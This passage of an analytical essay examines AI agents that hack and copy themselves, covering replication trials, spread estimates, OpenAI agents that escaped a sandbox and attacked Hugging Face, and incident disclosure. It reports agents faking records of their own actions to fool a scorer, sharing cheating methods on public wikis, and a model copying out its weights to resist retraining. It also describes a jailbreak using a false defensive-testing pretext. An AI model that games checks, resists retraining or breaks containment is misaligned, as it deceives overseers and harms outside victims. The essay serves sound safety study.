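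She later explained that after another jump of the same size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company. She expects leading models to be capable of this within about six months of her August essay. Such a group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. Some readers of the essay misunderstood her six-month estimate, which covers only the first step of keeping a hidden group running.

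The 50% is an impression, because nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. The first step is more concrete, but the evidence on it is mixed. The agents built tools to falsify records of their own actions, and these tools could also deceive human investigators. However, the agents built them to fool an automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Cotra replies that the agents could easily have hidden from people if that had been their aim.

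One reader objected that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description of a system that is simply trying very hard to complete its task. On that view, the danger should end when the task does. The strongest evidence against it is that some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that other agents could learn how the scorer worked. A system trying only to complete its own task would have no reason to do this. However, several of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the answer too early. One with a large budget left hesitated before agreeing, and reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Because these agents thought they had little to lose, their choice is weak evidence that they had taken on goals beyond their task.

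## How far laboratory success carries over to real networks

To spread outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find machines it could reach and break into, including some with processors able to run its model. It would have to transfer very large files without being stopped, and its copies would have to last long enough to make more. Researchers supplied most of these conditions in the trials, so a high success rate there is consistent with almost any rate of spread elsewhere.

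### A simulator that reached 13,000 copies

Palisade built a public simulator to show what would happen if agents spread as effectively in the real world as in its trials. The Decoder reports that a simulated Claude Opus agent produced 13,000 copies within 12 hours. The simulator combines the copying times and success rates that Palisade measured and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. Palisade calls the result an upper limit because its test machines had weak defences and the agents did not have to find out which ones to attack.

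A simple formula gives a number of similar size. Suppose that every copy attacks one new machine per cycle and that no copy ever stops running. Let *p* be the chance of success against a usable machine, *u* the share of machines that are usable, and *n* the number of cycles. One agent then becomes

(1 + *p* × *u*)ⁿ agents.

With 50-minute cycles, 12 hours contain 14.4 cycles. If the agent succeeds 81% of the time and every machine is usable, one agent becomes roughly 5,000 (1.81¹⁴·⁴). If only one machine in a hundred is usable, the average is about 1.1 agents, so the agent has probably not copied itself.

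This calculation mixes Opus 4.6's 81% success rate at installing a stand-in with the roughly 50 minutes per hop that Qwen3.6-27B took in the four-country chain. It shows which assumptions matter most, but it is not a forecast.

| Assumptions | Agents after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| 50-minute cycle, 81% success, every machine usable | about 5,000 |
| The same with a 60-minute cycle | about 1,200 |
| The same with a 45-minute cycle | about 13,000 |
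| The same with a 30-minute cycle | about 1.5 million |
| 50-minute cycle, one machine in ten usable | about 3 |
| 50-minute cycle, one machine in a hundred usable | about 1.1 |
| 50-minute cycle, every machine usable, but the copies succeed only 19% of the time | fewer than 50 |

Air and colleagues say each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. The result varies by a factor of more than a thousand within that range alone.

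The last row corrects for Opus 4.6 having left behind a weaker Qwen model instead of a copy of itself. Even with a 30-minute cycle, an Opus agent whose copies were all Qwen models would lead to fewer than 300 agents in 12 hours. Reaching the simulator's figure of 13,000 therefore seems to require copies as capable as Opus, unless each copy attacks several machines at once. Nobody outside Anthropic could make such copies without stealing the weights.

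The share of usable machines matters even more than the cycle time, and a usable machine has to meet several conditions at once. If one in ten reachable machines has a flaw that the agent can exploit, and one in ten of those has suitable processors, only one in a hundred is usable. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent would not spend 50 minutes on every unsuitable machine. It could check many quickly and attack only the promising ones.

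### Finding machines to break into

No published trial has measured how often an agent searching the open internet finds a machine it can use. Such a trial would mean attacking strangers' computers. The nearest evidence is an Anthropic research model that scanned about 9,000 online targets and broke into one before it stopped. This single case doesn't establish a success rate, but it suggests that scanning takes an agent little effort and that finding a machine that is both vulnerable and powerful enough is harder.

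The evidence is better on whether agents can obtain usable flaws. When a developer fixes a flaw in open-source software, the fix often becomes public before users receive the update. Anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Firefox browser with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and an attacker could reuse each attack against many of them, so the cost per victim could be very small.

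An agent would need more than this attack to copy itself. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker also has to set up a malicious website and get someone to visit it. The attack then gives access only to files on that person's computer, not the full control that agents gained in Palisade's and Toronto's trials. It also reaches ordinary personal computers, few of which could run a large model.

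The number of known flaws is growing. In October 2026, developers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called the month "Black October". Disclosure leads to fixes, but attackers also learn from it where to look. Whether an agent then finds more vulnerable machines depends on how quickly owners install the fixes. If AI speeds up discovery but installation stays slow, the number of exploitable machines could rise for a while even as the software becomes safer.

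### Processors able to run the model

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the stand-in that Opus installed, runs on two data-centre processors, so the simulator's 13,000 copies would need 26,000 processors if each were a copy of that model. Air and colleagues give a rental price of $5 to $8 an hour for a pair. At that price, the agents would be using $65,000 to $104,000 worth of computing every hour, much of it presumably stolen.

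Air and colleagues expect the shortage of servers with suitable processors to ease, because companies are installing more processors and capable models are getting smaller. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

Growth in the world's supply of processors does not necessarily mean that an intruder can reach more of them. A large data centre with a professional security team is a much harder target than Palisade's web application. About 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States, so an agent that needed a lot of computing power would find most of the new capacity under a single legal system, unlike the four machines in Palisade's chain.

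Smaller models may do more to increase the number of possible hosts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the general performance of the best models within a year. If this also held for hacking and long tasks, gaming computers could host models as capable as the frontier models of a year earlier. Agents might also avoid the hardware problem by sharing processors, as the Toronto worm did, or by splitting a model across weak devices.

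Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that self-replication by something as powerful as Mythos is "not currently feasible" because of the resources it needs. But a person who deliberately released an agent could rent the first few machines, and the smaller Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's trials run on a single processor that costs one or two dollars an hour.

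### Moving large files unnoticed

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 16 minutes if nothing else is using the line. At 100 megabits per second, it takes more than two and a half hours, about three times as long as the whole 50-minute cycle. Palisade's agents worked between rented cloud machines or inside one server, where connections are usually fast.

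Experts who spoke to Live Science expected transfers of this size to stand out on a monitored company network. Air and colleagues agree that a self-copying agent would leave signs, such as large transfers and unusual processor use. But they argue that similar activity is routine at organisations that work on AI, which are also the most likely to own suitable processors. This argument is sensible, although a security team could still notice that a transfer was going to an unfamiliar destination. No published trial has tested either view by having an agent move a model across a monitored network.

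This obstacle should shrink along with the models, and a worm that copied only its harness would avoid most of it.

### Lasting after discovery

Air and colleagues contrast the time it takes to make a copy with the median time an organisation takes to detect an intrusion, which the security company Mandiant put at ten days in 2024. Ten days is enough for 288 cycles of 50 minutes. Even if only one machine in a hundred is usable, a copy that survives for ten days would make about 2.3 further copies (288 × 0.81 × 0.01). So a worm that barely spreads in 12 hours could still grow over several weeks. By the same calculation, it would die out if fewer than about one machine in 230 were usable.

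The ten-day figure may be a poor guide to a copy that has to run a large model. An intruder who quietly reads email uses almost no computing power, but the model would occupy expensive processors that somebody probably wants to use. Owners may watch these processors more closely as they become more valuable. *Import AI 467* (Clark 2026) relays an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a processor able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. Higher prices would also make the processors more attractive to thieves.

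In the summer accidents, one defender reacted within an hour, while two victims noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Defenders who find one copy can tell others what signs to look for, but this works less well if each copy sets itself up differently, as copies did in the trials by Air and colleagues.

No published trial has tested whether copies can survive while someone is trying to remove them. This is the least studied of the four conditions, and the evidence does not show whether it is getting easier or harder to meet. Better models may recover from more setbacks, but defenders can use them too.

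### Why the gap between open and closed models matters

Only open-weight models can copy themselves without stolen weights, so real-world copying depends on how capable these models are and how soon they match today's best closed models.

Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated this gap for Epoch AI in October. They used an index that combines many hacking benchmarks into one score. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the closed models on either side of it:

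| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | September 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Autumn 2026 | 171 |

They add that some scores come from only a few tests. A difference of two or three points may therefore mean little, and the gap in months depends on such differences.

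AISI made a similar estimate in July, putting the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Both ends of the range come from one model, GLM-5.2, which did worse on longer tasks. AISI found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, then four months old, on short hacking tasks, but only about as well as Opus 4.5, then seven months old, on cyber ranges. NIST also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

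The difference between those two comparisons is large for self-copying, since Opus 4.6 left a working copy in 81% of runs in Palisade's trials and Opus 4.5 did so in 16%. Copying is a long task, which is a reason to expect GLM-5.2 to do worse than Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 succeeded on Anthropic's simulated devices, but those had no locks, so that result does not settle the question.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as advance notice of when a capability will be available without a closed model's protections. More recently, it found that the gap had broadly held while openly available models had become more capable. The protections on open-weight models are weak even before anyone tries to remove them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.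 On safety, it didn’t*.

So far, stronger open-weight models have not led to an obvious disaster. Lambert wrote in early October that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had visibly changed in the month since its release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had been open from the start. The comparison is generous to GLM-5.3, which scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, and a month is a short time for attackers to develop attacks and for others to discover them. After Black October, Lambert said he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a damaging period of disruption.

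### A spying campaign run largely by agents

People have used AI agents to attack real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected and stopped. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

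According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was running defensive tests for a security company. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security critics were sceptical. The blog post *Anthropic's AI attack story* objects that Anthropic published none of the technical traces that usually accompany this kind of report, such as the internet addresses the attackers used and identifying codes for their files. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces, and outside researchers can use them to check the account.

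Anthropic's account could be true despite the missing traces. Unlike outsiders, the company could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, and it had some reason to keep details private. But outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure, and it is unclear what it measures. If it is the share of individual actions, agents may have done most of the routine work while people made the few decisions on which the campaign depended. Anthropic also sells Claude, so a report of the model's power is partly good publicity.

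Even on Anthropic's account, the campaign differs from self-copying because Claude kept running on servers that Anthropic could control, so the company could disrupt the operation. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would not risk this kind of disruption.

Later reports make stronger claims on less evidence. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) states that suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country, which it does not name, by mid-August. Booz Allen is a consultancy that works for the US government, and its report urges the United States to speed up AI-driven attack and defence, which is a reason to wait for a second source.

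### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance said the hackers had spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and the company's own internal AI tools (summarised in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews*, 2026).

Commentators disagreed about how much AI had to do with the Binance theft. A day after it, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, quoted Eric Schiffer's warning that it signalled a coming wave of AI attacks. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, was more careful about timing, writing that AI would "soon" make such thefts much worse. Both articles appeared before Binance explained how the hackers had got in.

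Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. This is plausible for an operation that relied on fake interviews, but the experts' belief is about how these groups generally work and doesn't show that AI made this theft possible.

After Binance published its account, attention moved to the company's own use of AI. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed employees who were "vibe coding", or having an AI system write software from a plain-language description. The security executive Ori Segal similarly argued in The Jerusalem Post article *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the hijacked AI tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other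 steps.

Segal's reading fits the published facts best. An AI tool with access to sensitive systems is useful to whoever controls it, and these hackers apparently took control of one that Binance had already installed. The incident has little bearing on whether agents can break in by themselves, and it didn't involve an agent copying itself. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency exchanges suffered huge thefts long before capable AI agents existed, so they are a poor place to look for a new kind of harm.

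### Whether any model has copied itself in the wild

As of early December 2026, no model has been publicly confirmed to have copied itself from one real organisation's machines to another's outside an experiment. Neither Anthropic's account of the spying campaign nor Binance's account of the theft describes such a case, and investigators found none in the summer accidents.

Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing power into money, which is one of the skills in the definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, but the agent is not reported to have copied itself.

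The lack of a confirmed case is fairly strong evidence against a large outbreak, because thousands of copies would use thousands of processors and someone would probably have noticed. It is much weaker evidence against a few copies on neglected servers, because the servers' owners might not have found the copies, or might have removed them without recognising or reporting them.

### Which danger comes first

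Watkins considers self-copying less urgent than ransomware, stolen passwords and other familiar crimes, and the cases so far support him. People directed both the spying campaign and the Binance theft, and neither crime required a model that could copy itself.

Air and colleagues put more weight on how hard it would be to regain control of agents that had begun to spread. They also expect agents to have more reason to spread in future, because AI companies train them for increasingly long tasks, and an agent does better at a long task if it keeps running and has more resources. They cite an experiment as evidence that models can act this way. After researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, it tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the comparison condition. The behaviour therefore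 depended heavily on a situation that the researchers had created.

The two positions are compatible, since one is about which harm is likely to come first and the other is about which would be hardest to reverse. They also overlap, because a criminal or a government might deliberately release a self-copying agent and then lose control of it. Most criminals want money and have a reason to keep control of their tools, but the NotPetya worm did enormous damage without any AI. The practical disagreement is over how much to spend now on a danger that has not appeared outside experiments. The answer depends largely on whether defenders would have time to react after the first real case.

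Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending agents. He suggests that people may need to release their own agents to act like white blood cells. This would be risky, because a defensive agent that entered other people's machines to remove an intruder would also be trespassing and could make mistakes. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* makes a more modest proposal, that organisations adapt the worm to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks.

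Lambert argues that open-weight models also provide balance, because defenders can use them too. Hugging Face's experience supports this, since it had to use an open-weight model to analyse the attack on its systems. Defenders also have an advantage over attackers because they own the machines and can usually read their own source code. Those with access to the best closed models have about half a year to look for flaws before an open-weight model of similar ability is released.

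The Firefox test shows where that argument can fail. The developers had already found the flaws and written the fixes, but the fixes helped the model build attacks before users were protected. Defenders have to update every machine, because an attacker needs only one that has not received the fix. AI helps defenders as much as attackers only if organisations also install fixes faster, and a better model does not do that for them. Lambert notes a Wall Street Journal report that Black October strained emergency response teams, and takes this as a sign that the system is working, but it could equally be a sign that people have become the slowest part of the system.

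### How developers' safety frameworks rank replication

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities would lead them to add protections or delay a release. Air and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that replication had become less important in two of the best-known frameworks.

| Framework | Earlier position of replication | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A trigger for the stricter protections of safety level 3 | A "checkpoint" in 2024 that did not require those protections, then absent from the level 3 thresholds in 2026 |
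| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A tracked category that could hold up a release | A research category since 2025 that no longer does |

Air and colleagues describe these changes but don't give the companies' reasons. One possible justification is that an agent has to break into machines before it can spread to them, so a limit on hacking ability would already apply to most dangerous models. OpenAI still uses hacking as a release category and rated both Astra models "Critical" in it.

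Palisade's results cast doubt on whether a limit on hacking is enough, because Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were almost equally good at breaking in but differed greatly at copying. The frameworks also apply only to the companies that adopt them, and the models best placed to copy themselves are open-weight ones that other companies have already released.

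## How such findings should be reported

Almost everything the public knows about agents that break into computers or copy themselves comes from the people who built the agents or whose tests went wrong. If these people release too little detail, nobody else can check their claims, but too much detail may save an attacker months of work. Within about a month of each other in 2026, two research groups made opposite choices about how much to release.

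### Releasing the code or holding it back

Palisade published its study on 7 May with nearly everything needed to repeat it. Air and colleagues released the test set-up, the instructions they gave the agents and the scripts for running the trials, and put records of the runs online.

In June, the Toronto team published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, but only the team has access to the worm's source code, the agents' configuration and the experimental data. The paper outlines the harness but omits the agent's tools and much of the method that guides its reasoning. Before publishing, the researchers sought advice from several offices at their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. They report that these conversations affected how they contained the worm, who could see the code and what they published.

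They plan to let vetted researchers apply to use the worm for defensive work under usage agreements. They also plan to release the test network publicly, without the worm, once the paper is formally published.

The case for Palisade's choice is that it lets other people find mistakes and prepare. A security company can study the recorded runs to learn what network activity looks like when a model is being copied. A laboratory can test next year's model against the same targets and see whether the success rate has risen.

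The Toronto researchers argue for withholding details because the methods that prove the threat is real would also help someone build malware. They weighed each detail by how much removing it would hurt other researchers' understanding of the threat. They claim only that withholding stops attackers from using the details to speed up their work. This limited claim is realistic, because other skilled groups now know that a small open-weight model is enough, and some could probably build a similar harness.

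Both decisions look reasonable, because the two teams had different things to release. Palisade's targets were small applications written for the study, so an attack on them works nowhere else. Its open-weight agents ran on general-purpose harnesses that the team had not tuned and that anyone could already download. The Toronto harness is more sensitive, because the team credits it with much of the worm's success. Publishing a harness like that in full would be much harder to defend, particularly since withholding code is the only choice a team can later reverse.

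### What outsiders can check

With Palisade's material, a reader can open a run that the team counted as a success and check whether the copied model answered. The reader can also check whether the team sorted refusals correctly, which matters because refusals make up nearly half of all attempts. Readers can trace odd figures to their cause, too. For example, one table gives a step a success rate of 119%, because 107 runs gained full control of the target although only 90 had signed in to it. According to a note, the flaw in that application let agents take control without signing in.

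Openness doesn't make a trial more realistic or guarantee that anyone can repeat it. The runs with Qwen should stay repeatable for as long as people keep the model files, but repeating the runs with Claude and GPT depends on companies continuing to offer those versions.

The counts published in the Toronto paper are detailed enough for readers to check its arithmetic and see, for example, that the widely reported share of machines taken over was too high. But readers cannot watch a run, learn which model the team used, or test one of the paper's most important conclusions, that the harness made the difference. Vetted access would let a few specialists do this, and everyone else would have to trust them.

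Releasing the test network may be more useful than giving access to the worm. Anyone could then run a conventional worm on the same machines, a comparison the team did not make.

Releasing records with the dangerous parts removed is a third option. After the July attack, Hugging Face asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents did. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* says OpenAI might first have to remove passwords and details of exploitable flaws, but researchers could study the agents' behaviour without them. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when the article appeared. It later showed about 1,300 records to three outside investigators.

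### OpenAI's account of its own accident

Researchers who plan a trial can decide in advance what to publish. After an accident, the organisation responsible usually holds most of the records and has reasons to keep some private.

OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, left out much about the attack. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that the security company Penligent had listed eight details that were still undisclosed, including what task the models had been given and why they chose Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later became one of the outside investigators, posted a list of 13 points to explore.

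Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes further disclosures in August. OpenAI staff gave a conference talk on 5 August, and on 26 August the company published a 37-page report and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

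METR published the terms on which its two staff members and Greenblatt worked:

| Subject | Terms | What this ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards | The message boards that agents had used since May, and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, up from a planned two | Reading most of the material without help from AI |
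| Questions | Seven, all about the incident and the agents' behaviour | How training produced the behaviour, whether safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI investigated |
| Data | Records that OpenAI selected or supplied on request | Searching OpenAI's systems directly, or putting questions to the main model involved |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Full control over the published text |
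| Money | No payment, but free use of GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing directly, though the analysis depended on OpenAI's model |

OpenAI twice invited the investigators back because of gaps in the data, and both times they substantially expanded and revised their findings. If they had stopped at the planned two-day limit, they would have published a noticeably different account.

OpenAI seems to have used its right to redact sparingly. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they marked, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model that carried out most of the attack. That information is relevant to why the agents behaved as they did, a question the terms had also excluded.

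Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, puts the value of the investigators' free use of GPT-5.6 Sol at about $400,000 and reports their warning that relying on AI could weaken their work. With more than six days, they could have read more of the records themselves.

### A good precedent or a poor one

The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent" for outside study of this kind of incident. They had seen over a thousand unredacted records, including the agents' written reasoning, and had questioned nine OpenAI researchers while the company's own inquiry was still running. They thanked OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming.

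The same terms alarmed others. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". One reader praised the investigators but objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent inquiry. This reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and wanted the law to require it for serious incidents if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

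*METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes OpenAI's own August report as disappointing because it mostly confirmed known facts and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. The post is far more positive about the outside investigators' report, published the same month. That contrast supports the investigators' view that giving them access was worthwhile. It is also a reason to give outside investigators a wider scope, since OpenAI's decisions and safety culture were among the subjects they had agreed not to examine.

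In late August, two outsiders searching the open web found that OpenAI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and had used it to share ways of cheating on tasks. This activity dated from May, before the period the investigators could examine. According to The Next Web, which cites Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks without making it public.

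Fortune (2026) then reported traces of OpenAI's agents on 12 more websites, including close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. None of this was as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, but a reader who relied on the two August reports would have underestimated how widely the agents had been communicating on other people's websites.

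OpenAI also left out the prompt, the exact instructions it gave the agents. Forlini explains that ExploitGym has standard prompts that a company can use unchanged or adapt. OpenAI did not answer when she asked why its version was missing. METR's summary shows that the agents were told to use one particular flaw, but not whether they were also urged to keep trying at all costs, or how clearly the prompt separated the test from the outside world. Anyone trying to learn whether different wording would have prevented the attack would need the original prompt, and publishing it would probably have helped attackers very little.

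Hugging Face, the victim, had published a more technical account four weeks earlier, with code and evidence from its own systems. Some of OpenAI's caution may have been justified, because its agents had used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, but that reason doesn't apply to the prompt.

### Telling the people affected

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* measures the delay from the attack on 11 July. For most of that time, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, so a rule requiring prompt notice would have changed little unless it also required better monitoring.

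Anthropic and AISI found their incidents in their own records or through their own alerts. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, so the public might never have heard of it if Anthropic had kept quiet. Anthropic published before it had reached the third organisation. Waiting would have been fairer to that organisation, but failing to reach a victim can't justify an indefinite delay, and Anthropic could warn other companies without naming it.

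AISI's agents approached individual people, in some cases under invented identities. Those people presumably could not tell that the messages came from a government test. Notifying them is useful even if the attack failed, because they may still have a malicious file or be wondering who targeted them.

AISI's first account was also more settled than Anthropic's. AISI reported on every run of a single test, counted both failed and successful attempts, and said it was unsure what the main agent had understood. Anthropic had many more records to search and has since revised both its count of incidents and its explanation of them.

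Anthropic deserves credit for those corrections, since it could have left the July account alone. But first accounts get the most attention, and people keep repeating them. The outside investigators disputed OpenAI's explanation that its agents wanted the answers to their test, but a day later Jackson and Ford's article about the investigation still gave that as the motive.

### "Escaped", "self-replicated" and "went rogue"

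Journalists, officials and researchers have used the same few words for very different events.

The word "escaped" fits OpenAI's agents in one sense, because they broke through the barriers of a sandbox, but only the agents' commands got out, and the models kept running on OpenAI's computers. The word does not fit Anthropic's agents, which used a connection that someone had left open, or AISI's, which had internet access from the start.

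The essay *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that outsiders should not have to take a company's word for this. Every time an agent gets out of a sandbox, the company should demonstrate that the agent did not leave a copy of itself running elsewhere. The essay concedes that such a copy does not seem very likely in OpenAI's case. Nobody can prove with complete certainty that no copy exists, but a large model's weights are hard to move without leaving a trace. A company could therefore state whether it had checked its records for outgoing transfers of that size and how complete those records were.

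"Self-replicated" fits Palisade's Qwen agents but not its Claude and GPT agents, which installed a stand-in model rather than a copy of themselves. The term only partly fits the Toronto worm, because its copies in the week-long runs shared a model that ran elsewhere. Min's phrase "AI chatbots copying themselves" is misleading in another way, because "chatbots" suggests programs that answer questions, while these agents had command lines and orders to attack.

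The word also makes an old ability sound new. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades. To his knowledge, nobody has made it do so outside a laboratory with a language model running on the captured machines. Unlike "self-replicating AI", the description "an agent copied its own model to a server it had broken into" conveys what was new about Palisade's trials.

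"Went rogue" can mean that an agent broke its instructions, or that it had developed aims of its own. Neither meaning fits the Palisade and Toronto agents, which attacked because researchers told them to. The first meaning fits the OpenAI agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined it anyway. Whether the second fits any of them is disputed. Scientific American used the phrase in its headline about AISI's test, where nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The article's subheading used "took unauthorised actions", which is less vivid but implies less.

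Wording can also shift the blame. Willison (2026) calls the Hugging Face attack an "accidental cyberattack" by OpenAI, which puts responsibility on the company. "Accidental" fairly describes OpenAI's intent, but it could suggest that the agents got into Hugging Face by accident, when they worked at it for days. A group of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" a model, which sounds like a deliberate release.

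### Whether alarming disclosures are advertising

When a company says its model is dangerous, it also implies that the model is powerful, which can make the warning look like marketing. Willison's post links to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asks in its title whether the attack was the first known runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". Anthropic's report on the Chinese spying campaign, which contained little technical evidence that others could check, has raised a similar suspicion.

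A publicity stunt is an implausible explanation for the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion first, and OpenAI's later admission led to a subpoena and demands that it stop testing. If OpenAI had wanted attention, it would also have had little reason to keep quiet about the German wiki.

A weaker charge, that companies describe real events in words that flatter their products, is more convincing. In a July statement quoted by KQED, OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Customers could easily have taken this to mean that an impressive product was coming. In its August report, OpenAI described the same model as an internal research prototype that it had not intended to release.

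Research groups benefit from alarming headlines too, since attention helps them raise money and influence policy. Anyone who suspects Palisade of exaggerating can read the records of its runs. The general public can't check the Toronto team's runs this way, which is a real drawback of withholding them, even when withholding is the right decision. Careful wording therefore matters more for groups that keep their data private. Yet both papers say that the threat is no longer hypothetical or theoretical, without saying in the same sentence that the researchers had made every target vulnerable.

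### Facts that a report needs

Six facts are enough to prevent most of these misunderstandings. The table compares how far the public accounts of three cases supply them.

| Fact | Palisade's trials | Toronto worm | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent was told | All 22 versions of the instructions published | Task described, agent's configuration withheld | Summary published, exact prompt missing |
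| Which safeguards were on | Models could refuse, and the team counted refusals | An open-weight model, beyond any company's control | OpenAI's misuse filters were off |
| What it attacked | Four applications made for the study, set-up released | 33 machines described, release planned | Hugging Face and some services that OpenAI has not named |
| How many runs | 1,153 attempts, including refusals | 15 runs of a week each | Tens of thousands of agents launched, about 700 in the attack |
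| What people did to help | Named the target and restarted agents between most steps | Provided processors, copying software and documents on new flaws | No human direction of the attack reported |
| What the agent copied | Its own weights and harness, or a stand-in's | The harness, and in a separate test the model | No copied model reported |

The number of runs is easy to leave out when a result is dramatic, as in Palisade's account of its chain across four countries. Human help is even easier to leave out, and many retellings of how GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA omit it.

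When a report describes an accident, readers also need to know how the organisation discovered it, when it told those affected, and which records it has not yet searched. Knowing which records were still unsearched would have been especially useful in July, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet disclosed everything its agents had done.

These facts would not help an attacker much. A team can state that an agent exploited a known flaw in an undefended web application without explaining how it did so, so the Toronto team's reasons for withholding its harness do not justify a vague summary.

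### Demands from state prosecutors

Disclosures so far have been largely voluntary, and officials in the United States have begun trying to change that. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records and demanded protection for employees who report wrongdoing. They also asked the company to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so responsibly.

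The records include staff concerns about safeguards, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's agents and the company's internal reviews. METR's terms excluded much of this. Later in August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, which OpenAI cannot simply decline as it could a request. But an order to preserve documents doesn't make them public, and prosecutors may keep what they collect confidential unless a case reaches court.

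Incomplete early accounts also affected the letter, which relied on public reporting and so described a single agent whose purpose was to steal an answer key. Three weeks later, the outside investigators described about 700 agents with a different main purpose.

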